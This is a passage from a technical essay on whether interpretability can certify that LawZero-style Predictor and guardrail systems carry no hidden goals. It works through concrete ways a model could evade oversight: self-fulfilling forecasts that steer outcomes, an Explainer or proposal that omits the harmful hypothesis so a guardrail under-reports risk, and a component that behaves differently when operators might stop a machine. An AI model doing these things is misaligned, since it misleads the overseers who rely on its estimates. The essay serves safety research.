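These are a "soft" form of the Bellman equation, the central equation of planning, which sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the value of the best that can follow. The ordinary version takes the maximum of Q over the actions. The soft version comes close to that maximum when one action is much better than the others. For example, V is 0.31 when the Q values are 0 and −1, but 0.00005 when they are 0 and −10. The maximum is 0 in both cases.

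The softness makes this an imperfect planner. In the one-step example, the system stops the machine only 82% of the time, so the machine lasts the week with probability 0.77. Always stopping it would raise that to 0.9. Levine shows that the posterior maximises expected reward plus entropy, which here is a bonus for spreading choices over several actions. Engineers set the size of this bonus with a number called the temperature. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every reward, so the weights 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.81 and 0.04, and the probability of stopping rises to 0.95. In the limit of zero temperature, the soft equations become the ordinary Bellman equations and the system always takes the best action, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also explains.

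### Replacing sums with maxima

Belief propagation can also be converted directly into an ordinary planning algorithm. It multiplies weights along each course of events and adds up the results over different courses. To find the single best course instead, a planner can add log weights along each course and take the maximum over courses. The algorithm keeps the same structure because multiplication distributes over addition, ab + ac = a(b + c), and addition distributes over maximum, max(a + b, a + c) = a + max(b, c). In both cases, this property lets the algorithm summarise everything beyond a certain point in one message.

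For the spare part, the two versions run side by side like this:

| Step | Add and multiply weights | Take maxima and add logs |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, part in stock | (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55 | max(−0.11, −1.61) = −0.11 |
| Tuesday, no part | (0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.15 | max(−2.30, −1.61) = −1.61 |
| Monday, order | 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 | −0.22 − 0.11 = −0.33 |
| Monday, don't order | 0.15 | −1.61 |
| Result | Order with probability 0.75 | Order, then repair |

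The right-hand column is dynamic programming, the family of methods that solve a long problem by working backwards through smaller ones. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) traces this backward reasoning to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1913 to prove a result about optimal strategies in chess.

When the world is partly random, a good planner should take the maximum over its own actions, which it controls, and the average over chance events, which it doesn't. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) derives this combination from a message-passing algorithm. In a standard decision problem, the backward messages equal the value of each state, and the forward messages equal the probability of visiting each state under the best policy. One backward and one forward pass give the exact optimum, and the result is value iteration, a textbook planning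 algorithm. When a state consists of many interacting variables, the method is only approximate.

An attention head could approximate either averaging or taking a maximum. It exponentiates scores to get weights, so it averages over positions when the scores are similar and nearly selects one when a single score is much higher. Finding that a network passes messages therefore doesn't show whether the messages carry averages or maxima, and researchers need an input on which the two disagree. Suppose one action leads to a state with one option of weight 0.9 and four of weight 0, while another leads to a state with five options of weight 0.4. Adding the weights gives 0.9 for the first action and 2.0 for the second, so the second gets a probability of 0.69. Taking maxima gives 0.9 and 0.4, so the planner takes the first.

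This test distinguishes between two ways of planning. It wouldn't rule out planning in a network that passed averages, because the system that ordered the spare part with probability 0.75 also used averages.

Good decisions are equally poor evidence of the steps that produced them. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* proves that every policy of a certain optimal kind satisfies the backward-induction relation. A stored table of the best moves would satisfy it too. Levine describes ways to train networks that output the policy or the value of each action directly. The planning in such a network may have happened during training, so researchers could find no backward pass in the weights of a goal-directed system.

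### When luck enters the calculation

Exact inference makes a characteristic mistake when the world is random, and the mistake could help researchers recognise it. The backward message for an action with several possible outcomes gives:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log(average of exp(V(s′)))

Suppose a safe action always gives a value of −3, and a gamble gives 0 one time in ten and −100 otherwise. The gamble's average value is −90, but the formula ranks it above the safe action. Because exp(−100) is practically zero, the gamble scores log(0.1), or about −2.3. With equal starting weights, the posterior probability of gambling is 0.67. A loss of 1,000 instead of 100 wouldn't change that probability noticeably, because the exponential of either loss is practically zero.

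Levine describes the resulting behaviour as risk-seeking. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of both actions and chance events, so the calculation proceeds as if the system could influence chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls this optimism an artifact of exact inference.

The answer is correct as an inference, though, and is a mistake only when someone uses it as a plan. If an investigator knows that gambles succeed 10% of the time and safe actions 5% (equivalent to a reward of −3), and then learns that the attempt succeeded, they should conclude that someone probably gambled.

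Levine corrects the mistake by fixing the probabilities of chance events at their true values and letting only the choice of action depend on success. The formula then uses the ordinary average of V, which gives −90 for the gamble and −3 for the safe action.

So an interpretability researcher could check whether supposing that the goal is reached changes the network's estimates of chance events. If it does, the network is conditioning on success, as exact inference requires. If it changes only the estimates for actions, the network is probably planning competently. But Levine shows that the corrected method is also a recognised inference algorithm, a form of structured variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution with a simpler one that obeys chosen restrictions. Someone who certified networks by comparing them with a list of statistical algorithms would therefore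 approve the better planner too.

A planner that doesn't know how its world works also has to learn. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) reviews Levine's framework in light of this problem and presents K-learning, a modification that handles the statistical part in a principled way. A planner's activations may therefore contain real, correctly updated beliefs about the world alongside the messages that carry its goal, so finding the beliefs doesn't show that the goal messages are missing.

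### Sampling explanations in proportion to a score

LawZero's own plans have included a method closely related to planning. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object step by step and is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a score. In the 2025 version of the Scientist AI design, GFlowNets would sample theories in proportion to their posterior probability, produce short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of an answer, and choose experiments in proportion to how much information they were expected to provide.

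This is entropy-regularised planning, as Levine derives it, with building steps as actions. Each step has a deterministic result, so a sequence of steps has a weight of exp(total reward). If the only reward comes at the end and equals the logarithm of the object's score, this weight equals the score. If there is also only one way to build each object, the planner's posterior is the same as the GFlowNet's target distribution.

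The planner needs a correction when there are several ways to build an object. Suppose one explanation for a breakdown is "the bearing is worn", with a score of 2, and another combines "the belt is loose" with "the oil is low", with a score of 3. A GFlowNet should choose explanations in proportion to their scores, so it should choose the combined one 60% of the time. But the network can add those two statements in either order, so an uncorrected planner counts the score of 3 twice and chooses the combined explanation 75% of the time (6 out of 8). Dividing the score between the two orders restores 60%.

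Finding a planning recursion inside a LawZero system would therefore not show that the system pursues a goal in the world. The actions might be choices of which statement to add to an explanation, and the reward might be how well the explanation fits a fixed dataset. Lowering the temperature would make the same network an approximate optimizer, but it would still be optimizing an explanation. For example, raising the scores 2 and 3 to the tenth power gives the combined explanation 98% of the probability.

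The experiment chooser is different because its objects are experiments that people would then carry out in a laboratory. The designers proposed using the Predictor as a guardrail to screen its choices. The two uses could share all their training code and differ only in what the objects represent.

### What the variables stand for

Identifying the algorithm therefore requires knowing what its variables mean, which can't be read from the numbers in the tables. Levine points out that any uneven prior over actions can be moved into the reward without changing the answer. If operators stop the machine only one time in ten, the probability that they stopped it, given that it lasted the week, is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or 0.33. A planner with a uniform prior over the two actions, and rewards that weight them 0.09 and 0.18, would also stop the machine with probability 0.33. The same arithmetic can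 reflect either what operators usually do or what a planner prefers.

Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, has the same ambiguity. Levine shows that a discount is equivalent to a fixed chance at every step that the process ends. If researchers found a factor of 0.99 in a network's recursion, it could represent a preference for early rewards or an estimate that the machine has a 1% chance per day of being scrapped.

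Researchers could test whether a number in the network represents a belief or a preference by finding out what changes it. If they add a logbook to the input showing that operators usually stop the machine, a prior that operators will stop it should rise, while a preference for stopping should not change. If they add a record of machines that lasted far longer than expected, an estimate of the daily hazard should fall, but a preference for early rewards should not. These tests only work if the network reads its context well, and a preference could also depend on context, so they are better at finding a prior than at ruling out a preference.

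### Where the goal comes from

Someone may ask a Predictor, "Given that the machine lasted the week, did the operators stop it?" To answer honestly, the network has to condition on the machine lasting, which adds the goal's table to the calculation. The goal comes from the question and, since the Predictor has no memory, should not persist after the answer.

A goal factor would be a problem if it stayed when the question didn't include the condition. In belief propagation, an unobserved variable sends an uninformative message. If the question doesn't mention whether the machine lasts, the message from that variable should be (1, 1), and the probability of stopping should return to its starting value, 0.5. Researchers could remove the condition from a question and check whether the message becomes uninformative. If the probability stays at 0.82, the condition is coming from the weights.

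A standing factor of this kind would also distort answers unrelated to actions, because the messages reach every variable connected to the goal. In the original example, the correct probability that the machine has a fault after a positive test is 0.82. Suppose a machine with a fault lasts the week with probability 0.2, and one without a fault with probability 0.9. If the network also conditions on the machine lasting the week, the weights for fault and no fault become 0.45 × 0.2 and 0.10 × 0.9. Both equal 0.09, so the answer falls to 0.50.

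That answer would be right if the machine were known to have lasted the week, but as an answer to the operators' question it is wishful thinking, and it understates the risk just when they need to know about it. The network would have no separate step for deceiving anyone, and each message would follow the rules of belief propagation.

### Whether an answer is an action

The unknown variable in the planning example was an action, but a Predictor's answers can also affect the outcomes they forecast. Suppose a Predictor forecasts whether a supplier will go bankrupt. If it publishes a probability of 0.1, customers stay and the supplier fails with probability 0.1. If it publishes 0.9, customers leave and the supplier fails with probability 0.9. Both forecasts are accurate once published, so whatever picks between them is choosing how likely the supplier is to fail.

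Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold, which is the ordinary code around the Predictor, and not the Predictor itself, to choose among the consistent forecasts. The Predictor treats a published forecast as an intervention and estimates what would follow from publishing 0.1 and from publishing 0.9. The scaffold then chooses by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower estimated risk of harm.

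They give an example of what could go wrong if the Predictor made the choice itself. A number z moves up or down by one at each step, and the probability of an upward step equals the published forecast whenever the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is correct. A forecaster could steer z towards 10 by publishing 3/4 whenever z is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. Starting from zero, z would reach 10 in about 20 steps, and the forecasts would pass any test of accuracy.

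Consequence-invariance rules out the steering forecaster. Relabelling the future so that up becomes down is a symmetry of the problem, so a consequence-invariant forecaster must pull towards −10 on one side of zero as strongly as it pulls towards 10 on the other. At zero it must publish 1/2, whereas the steering forecaster publishes 3/4. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this symmetry doesn't exclude a forecaster that always pulls the number back to zero, because that forecaster respects it. They also acknowledge that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the Predictor's questions can express, which they don't analyse.

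Identifying the algorithm could provide evidence that accuracy tests and the training rules don't. In a factor graph, steering requires a route from the estimated effects of publishing an answer back to the answer itself. Researchers who had located the messages could look for that route, or change the estimated effects mid-calculation and see whether the answer changed. Without steering, the answer should change only if the question is about those effects, so the check has to distinguish such questions from ordinary ones.

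### Is planning on request harmless?

Bengio and colleagues argue that predicting agents is different from being one. An honest Predictor has to model other people's plans and deceptions, but its predictions describe the world and aren't made to influence it. On this view, a planning computation inside a Predictor is no more worrying than long division. If a user asks which move a grandmaster would play, the Predictor probably has to work out which moves are good to answer well, but the goal of winning is the grandmaster's.

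The argument seems right about the Predictor's own goals, provided the goal comes from the question each time. It is a weaker reason to stop worrying about the system. The designers of the Scientist AI acknowledged in 2025 that asking for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents, even without a formal reward. Sampling highly probable plans might work much like maximising a reward, and a goal that is hard to satisfy within the safety rules might lead to a plan that exploits a loophole in them. Bengio and colleagues' guarantees also do not cover the safety of agentic scaffolds.

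An accurate report of the Predictor's beliefs can be bad advice. Someone who asks "given that we succeeded, what did we do?" gets the posterior over actions, which gives the gamble in the earlier example a probability of 0.67. Anyone who followed that answer would usually lose 100.

A safer way to use a Predictor is to ask about the consequences of each action separately. It would give a probability of 0.9 that the machine lasts the week if the operators stop it and 0.2 if they don't. A person or a visible piece of code would then choose, so the network would need no goal factor. This works for two actions, but a plan with ten steps and ten options at each step has ten billion versions, so some component has to propose a few promising ones. A component that reliably proposes good plans is doing much of the planning. The designers could keep that component separate from the Predictor, but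 someone would still have to examine it.

The reply also affects what a certificate could establish. A Predictor that accurately forecasts skilled planners will probably contain something that computes good plans, as Claude seems to when it writes rhyming verse. An interpretability team that searched such a Predictor for planning would probably find it, but that would not show whether the network was safe. The team would have to show that every goal in those computations came from the question, and that the results reached the output only as predictions about somebody's behaviour.

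## Could a goal sit in the learned parts of a correct algorithm?

A network can carry out an inference algorithm correctly, without any planning, and still favour one outcome, because the algorithm doesn't specify all of its own inputs and settings. Importance weighting needs a proposal distribution to sample from, and belief propagation needs factor tables. Both need prior probabilities, and any sampling method needs a stopping rule. A trained network learns these parts, and what it learns could be biased.

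How much a biased slot matters depends on whether the rest of the procedure corrects it. Importance weighting does correct its proposal, within limits.

### Why the weights correct a biased proposal

In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. Suppose the guardrail estimates the risk of answering by considering three hypotheses about the user, which it draws from a learned proposal that rarely samples the dangerous one. The numbers are invented:

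| Hypothesis | Posterior | Chance of harm | Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a curious student | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.666 | 0.9 |
| B: a careless hobbyist | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.333 | 0.9 |
| C: a poisoner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 100 |

The true probability of harm is 0.006 + 0.015 + 0.09 = 0.111, and most of it comes from C.

Each weight is the posterior probability divided by the proposal's probability. In 100,000 samples, the proposal draws C about 100 times, and the total weights are about 60,000 for A, 30,000 for B and 10,000 for C, which match the posterior shares. This holds for any proposal that covers every hypothesis, because in n samples hypothesis z appears about n × q(z) times with a weight of p(z)/q(z), so q(z) cancels and the total weight is about n × p(z).

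So even if training had taught the proposal to avoid hypotheses that imply harm, the bias would disappear from the answer, given enough samples. An unweighted average of the same samples would settle at 0.024. But if the proposal never drew C, the weighted estimate would settle at 0.023, the chance of harm if the user is either A or B.

### How many samples are enough

With 50 samples, about 95% of runs (0.999⁵⁰) draw no sample of C and give an estimate near 0.023. In the remaining runs, a single sample of C outweighs all the others together, and the estimate is about 0.63 or higher. Hardly any run gives an estimate near 0.111. If the system withheld answers whose estimated chance of harm exceeded 0.05, it would release this one 19 times out of 20.

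Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the necessary and sufficient number of samples is, in many settings, roughly:

n ≈ exp(D), where D = Σ p(z) × log(p(z) / q(z))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the proposal is from the target. The number of samples can grow very quickly. Suppose an explanation consists of 100 independent statements, each true with posterior probability 0.7, and the proposal assigns each a probability of 0.5. The formula then gives about 3,700 samples, or about 14 million for 200 such statements.

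For the three hypotheses, however, D is 0.37 and the formula gives 1.4 samples, which is too few. The formula works when the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average under the posterior, but here they are either −0.1 or 4.6. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for estimating a single event's probability with small relative error. It uses the divergence between the proposal and the posterior restricted to that event. For C, that divergence is log(1,000), so about 1,000 samples are needed.

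Even 1,000 samples would miss C in 37% of runs. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for the estimate to converge. In this example, the number of samples must be large compared with 1,000, so that no single draw of C matters much. With 3,000 samples, 5% of runs still miss C. With 10,000, only about 57% of runs give an answer between 0.09 and 0.13.

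Beh and colleagues also prove that if a proposal gives an event far less probability than the target does, some sample sizes are large enough for sampling directly from the target but too small for importance weighting. With 100 samples, sampling directly from the posterior would draw C about ten times, while this proposal has only a 10% chance of drawing it at all. Importance weighting with a bad proposal can therefore do worse than direct sampling, but people use proposals because direct sampling is often impossible.

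Engineers usually have a fixed number of samples, and the same mathematics then limits how biased a proposal can safely be. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) covers both cases, the samples a given proposal needs and the bias a given number of samples allows, for several measures of divergence. It also gives specific quantities that importance sampling will probably get badly wrong with too few samples.

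### Why the samples don't reveal the problem

Practitioners often decide whether they have enough samples by estimating the variance from those same samples. In a run that misses C, all 50 weights are equal and the estimate has a standard error of about 0.003, but the true answer is more than 30 standard errors away. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that this kind of check is unreliable in general. For any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every problem, at which the check will probably pass. Their proof covers the plain estimate, and they leave open whether the self-normalised versions that practitioners prefer have the same flaw.

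Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest a different check, which repeats the run many times and averages the heaviest sample's share of the total weight. If the average is below, say, 0.01, the number of samples is probably sufficient. For 50 samples from the proposal above, the average share is about 0.05, so the check would correctly indicate that 50 is too few. But if the proposal drew C only once in a million samples, runs of 1,000 would have an average share of about 0.002 and pass the check, even though 99.9% of them would miss C. They give a similar counterexample.

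So a goal could sit in the proposal. A proposal that had learned to avoid hypotheses implying harm could lower the guardrail's estimates even if every weight was correct and every step matched the algorithm. Researchers could test for this by swapping in a different proposal and checking whether the answer changes. They could also mix in a second proposal that concentrates where the quantity of interest is largest, a remedy that Chatterjee and Diaconis attribute to Hesterberg. If each sample had a one-in-ten chance of coming from a component that always draws C, 50 samples would miss C in only 0.5% of runs. But somebody has to know about C to do this, so it protects only against dangers that people have already thought of.

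### The Explainer in LawZero's design

The Explainer in the 2026 Scientist AI design is a slightly different kind of learned proposal. Bengio and colleagues define it as a generative model that produces a small set of statements relevant to a question, possibly with a structure linking them. The Predictor then samples whether each statement is true, and the system averages the Predictor's answers over these samples. LawZero publicly compares the Explainer to a scientist proposing a theory to explain the Predictor's outputs, but in the technical design the statements also help determine those outputs.

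The Explainer chooses which statements to consider but not how often they are true. If it proposes "the user is a poisoner", the Predictor will make that statement true in about a tenth of the samples, so it will almost certainly be true in at least one of 50 samples. The Explainer could hide C only by not proposing it.

Whether this changes the answer depends on whether the Predictor is coherent. The law of total probability requires that:

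Q(y | x) = Σ Q(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

The sum runs over the possible truth values z of the proposed statements. If the Predictor obeys this law, any choice of statements gives the same average. Suppose the Explainer proposes only "the user is a careless hobbyist". A coherent Predictor gives a 0.137 chance of harm if the statement is false, because the user might be a poisoner. An incoherent one might overlook poisoners unless a statement mentions them, and give 0.01:

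| Statement proposed | Coherent Predictor | Incoherent Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The user is a careless hobbyist | 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.137 = 0.111 | 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.022 |
| The user is a poisoner | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.023 = 0.111 | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.023 = 0.111 |

The Explainer can change the incoherent Predictor's answer fivefold without proposing anything false. *Latent Coherence* (2026) makes the same general point, that if a predictor violates the law, its answers depend on how someone breaks up the question. It examines whether current frontier language models, which are not trained for this kind of coherence, already obey the law when they must infer an unstated variable from evidence.

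Bengio and colleagues expect that the Predictor's direct answers may be incoherent, and they include the Explainer partly to improve coherence. The Explainer therefore has the most room to steer the answers in the cases where the system relies on it most.

Their defence is that people can audit the Explainer's statements, which are in natural language, and that the Predictor checks them by assigning a probability to each. A rationale that looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion would have to violate the consistency constraints among these probabilities, and the training objective penalises such violations. They also require the Explainer to include certain statements. When a document makes a claim, for example, the Explainer must propose that the claim is true as one of the possible explanations.

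This is a good defence against false statements but a weaker one against omissions. An auditor who read the hobbyist explanation would find both the statement and its probability reasonable. The 0.01 is wrong, but that becomes obvious only when someone compares the answer with one that mentions poisoners. Training would penalise the mismatch if it made that comparison. But the Explainer also proposes the statements used in training, so a statement it never proposes could be missing from both the explanation and the training statements.

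Bengio has argued that a system like this may withhold knowledge but won't lie. That offers little reassurance because withheld knowledge doesn't always appear as uncertainty. In this example, leaving out a hypothesis produces a confident 0.022, which a guardrail would treat like any other low estimate.

Researchers could measure the Explainer's influence without understanding its weights. They could ask the same question with many different sets of statements, including some written by people trying to change the answer. If the answer barely changes, the Explainer can do little to steer it, at least on questions like those tested. The Explainer's training matters too. Bengio and colleagues say that any learned component that selects tool calls should be judged by whether it reduces the training loss, whatever its downstream effects, and the same rule would suit the Explainer.

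### Learned tables in belief propagation

Belief propagation has no equivalent of the weights with which to correct its tables. On a tree, it computes the exact posterior for whatever tables it is given, and passing more messages doesn't change the result.

A bias in a table can be hard to spot. In the fault example, the test factor's row for a faulty machine is (0.9, 0.1), the probabilities of a positive and a negative result. Suppose training had halved both numbers, to (0.45, 0.05). The ratio of positive to negative results would still be nine to one, so a researcher who compared that ratio with test records would find it correct. But halving the row has the same effect as lowering the prior probability of a fault. Before any test, the network would report a fault probability of 0.33 instead of 0.5, and after a positive test, 0.69 instead of 0.82.

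Adding up each row exposes this error, because the probabilities of all the results must sum to one. But factors don't have to be tables of probabilities. If the prior factor gave faults twice the usual weight, the two changes would cancel and every answer would be right. Researchers therefore need to check the distribution that the factors define together, as well as each table.

Real problems also need factors too large to store. A table joining ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 entries, and one joining 30 has more than a billion. A learned system would probably use smaller neural networks to calculate entries as needed. Finding belief propagation in the system would then explain how it combines the entries but not how the smaller networks produce them. One of those networks could contain an inner optimizer that returns the right entries except when a high answer would lead operators to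 stop the machine.

The algorithm does limit what such a network could do. A factor that joins only Fault and Test can't respond to what the operators are likely to do unless something else supplies information about them. Researchers can start by checking what each factor network receives as input. If engineers also keep every entry between 0.1 and 0.9, a single factor can change the odds of a neighbouring variable at most ninefold. Three factors that shift the odds in the same direction could change them 729-fold, so the limit is most useful against errors in a single factor.

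### The prior and the stopping point

A biased prior gives the same kind of wrong answer as a biased proposal, but more samples don't correct the error. If the prior odds of C were 100 times too low in the toxin example, the estimate would converge to 0.024 instead of 0.111. More evidence would correct this, since seven further observations, each twice as probable under C as under the alternatives, would multiply the odds of C by 128. Evidence can't raise a prior of zero, but Bengio and colleagues require their prior to give every causal model a nonzero probability.

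The prior is meant to be broad and neutral, for example by favouring models with shorter descriptions. The safety argument depends on this neutrality, so it doesn't cover a prior or dataset that someone has engineered to steer the posterior towards harm. Checking for consequence-invariance wouldn't reveal the problem, because the property is defined relative to the prior, and the exact posterior has it whatever the prior is.

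They do answer one version of the worry. If the posterior assigned a high probability to a hidden malicious agent having produced the data, it would also assign a high probability to the harm that agent would cause, so the guardrail would become more cautious. But a prior that gives too little weight to C makes the guardrail less cautious.

The stopping rule can introduce a bias even when everything else is correct. Suppose the system samples directly from the posterior, so it draws C a tenth of the time. It stops after ten samples if its estimated chance of harm is below 0.05, and otherwise continues to 1,000. In 35% of runs, the first ten samples don't include C, so the system stops and reports about 0.023. The other runs give answers close to 0.111. The average reported chance of harm falls to about 0.08. A rule that always stopped at ten samples would make larger errors in individual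 runs, but they would average out.

Researchers can check whether the number of samples depends on the running estimate. Belief propagation on a tree is less prone to this kind of bias because it finishes when every message has crossed the graph.

### Which slots need their own explanation

A correct procedure limits the effect of a biased proposal, provided that the proposal covers every possibility and there are enough samples. A coherent Predictor similarly limits the effect of a biased choice of statements. In both cases, researchers can test whether the condition holds without explaining the learned component.

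The procedure doesn't correct errors in factor tables, but researchers can check many of the tables against known frequencies. If an entry gives a faulty machine a 0.9 chance of testing positive, about 900 of 1,000 faulty machines should test positive, give or take about 10. If about 900 did, an entry of 0.85 would be clearly wrong. To check a prior, researchers could ask the network questions with little or no evidence, or test it on artificial worlds where they know the correct starting probabilities.

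A check like this can miss an entry that depends on context. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 machines were tested in situations where a high answer would have led operators to stop them, and that the entry falls to 0.5 only in those cases. The network would then predict 892 positive results, which is well within the normal variation around 900. Researchers who looked at those 20 machines separately would see that the network predicted 10 positive results while about 18 occurred, but to separate them they would already have to suspect that the prospect of stopping a machine affected the entry.

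Identifying the algorithm was supposed to spare researchers from guessing what a goal looks like. They face that problem again for any slot whose contents a network calculates from a wide context, including factor networks and learned stopping rules. For these, they must also identify the algorithm inside the network that fills the slot, which requires the same three premises.

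## How complete must the explanation be?

Premise 3 of the safety argument requires that nothing outside the identified algorithm affects the output. Probably no trained network meets this standard exactly. Even the 4,051-parameter transformers that Mohammadpour and Franke studied departed from Bayes' rule through many small misalignments. Anyone who uses an identification as evidence therefore has to decide how much unexplained computation is acceptable, but "90% explained" can mean several things.

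The completeness of an explanation can be measured by its input coverage (the range of inputs for which it holds), its network coverage (the parts of the network it describes), and its remaining error (the difference between its predictions and the network's outputs on the inputs it covers). An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others. For example, a list of the network's answers to ten questions has no error on those questions, but it covers no other inputs and describes no part of the network.

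### A circuit for choosing a name

The standard scores for explanations come from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, continues a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured the margin, the model's raw score for the right name (Mary) minus its raw score for the wrong one (John). Across 100,000 sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

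They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They then applied three criteria:

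- Faithfulness compares the circuit with the whole model. The circuit's average margin fell short by 0.46, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance.
- Completeness compares them again after both have lost the same heads. The two should stay close whichever heads of the circuit the researchers remove.
- Minimality checks that the circuit contains nothing superfluous. Every head changed the margin by at least 1% of its original value in some test.

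Minimality matters least for safety, because extra parts make an explanation harder to read but don't hide anything. Completeness matters a great deal. Suppose a network runs two copies of belief propagation, either of which is enough to get the right answer. Researchers who find only one copy have a faithful circuit. If they remove that copy from both the circuit and the network, the circuit stops working but the network still answers correctly, which shows that the circuit was missing something.

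GPT-2 has similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled the main heads that copy the name, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A simpler circuit without these backup heads had a margin only 0.1 below the whole model's, so on faithfulness alone it scored better than the fuller explanation. Faithfulness also compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If the model's margins on two sentences were 3 and 4, a circuit with margins of 5 and 2 would get a perfect score.

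A full completeness test would have to try every subset of the circuit's 26 heads, about 67 million in all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and the circuit stayed close to the model each time. They then searched for a bad case by choosing heads one at a time to make the difference between the circuit and the model as large as possible. They reached a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, so the circuit looked badly incomplete despite passing the earlier tests.

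The kind of test also affects which components it finds. Imagine an alarm that sounds if either of two sensors is active. Switching off one sensor while both are active changes nothing, so this test misses both, but switching on one while both are inactive sets off the alarm, so that test finds both. If the alarm needs both sensors, the results are reversed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines the two kinds of test for this reason.

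*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six other choices researchers have to make, such as whether to replace a head's output with zero, an average or its value on another input. No two of the studies it compares made all the same choices. Replacing outputs with averages has a particular weakness for safety, because it removes only the information that varies across the reference inputs. If every reference input came from a test bench with no operators present, a component that records whether operators are present would hold the same value throughout. Researchers would replace that value with itself and conclude that the component does nothing.

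The circuit also left out the feed-forward steps, which Wang and colleagues kept running normally in all their main experiments. Disabling any one of these steps after the first did little harm, but disabling all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. The 87% therefore includes the contribution of a large part of the model that the explanation doesn't describe.

The explanation covered only sentences built from 15 templates. Knowing that the circuit relies on spotting a repeated name, Wang and colleagues also wrote passages that repeated both names. One adds a sentence about Mary's good day between John and Mary's trip to the store and John's gift of some milk. The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of the original sentences. Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand what happens inside the model in these cases.

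Small changes in wording can matter for circuits that software finds too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives results for GPT-2 circuits that contain 5% of the model's connections. A circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 when the sentences included filler and −0.62 when they mentioned three people. (This score is higher for better circuits, unlike Wang and colleagues' difference.)

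### How much attribution graphs cover

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that explains one prompt at a time but can be applied to any prompt. Anthropic used it to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. Researchers train a transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's feed-forward steps using millions of features. Features are units that are usually inactive and often respond to something a person can name. An attribution graph then shows how the features active on a prompt lead to the output, with error nodes for whatever the transcoder gets wrong.

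With the error nodes included, the graph exactly reproduces the model's output. That isn't evidence for the explanation, because the error nodes absorb everything the transcoder fails to capture, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. The match also holds only for the prompt in question, since researchers calculate the errors separately for each input.

A harder test removes the error nodes, so the transcoder fully replaces the feed-forward steps. In this test, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer model matched the model's next token on 50% of prompts. To exclude trivial cases, they tested only prompts that the model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

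Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight on the nodes that influence the output most. Unlike Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, it doesn't involve removing parts. The replacement score is stricter, because it is the fraction of the influence from input to output that never passes through an error node. If a tenth of every node's input came from errors, only about 73% of the influence along a path with three such steps would avoid them.

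Later work has raised the scores somewhat. The software library *CLT-Forge* (2026) reaches higher values on two small models, while *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) gives averages for a new type of transcoder:

| Source | Measured on | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | One example prompt | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama | About 0.95 | About 0.8 |
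| *Cross-Layer TopK* | Average over 100 prompts | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The models and prompts differ, so the rows don't show a trend. Even at the best replacement score, about a fifth of the influence passes through something nobody can interpret. People also read a smaller graph than the one researchers score. In one case, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 to make it readable lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

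The scores also omit how the model chooses where to attend, because the method treats the attention weights as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph showed the answer, "B", coming from a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but left out the step that identified this option as correct. Investigating further, they found three other features that seem to mark the correct option, and experiments showed that these were crucial.

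Coverage can also drop sharply on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software, and it refused. They couldn't trace the refusal to its source because nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They say this may not be surprising, since the prompt was unlike the transcoder's training data. A safety case would depend heavily on inputs like this one.

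*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that a good substitute should also respond to changes as the original does. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by making the same changes in the graph's version of the computation and in the model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

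### Why averages mislead

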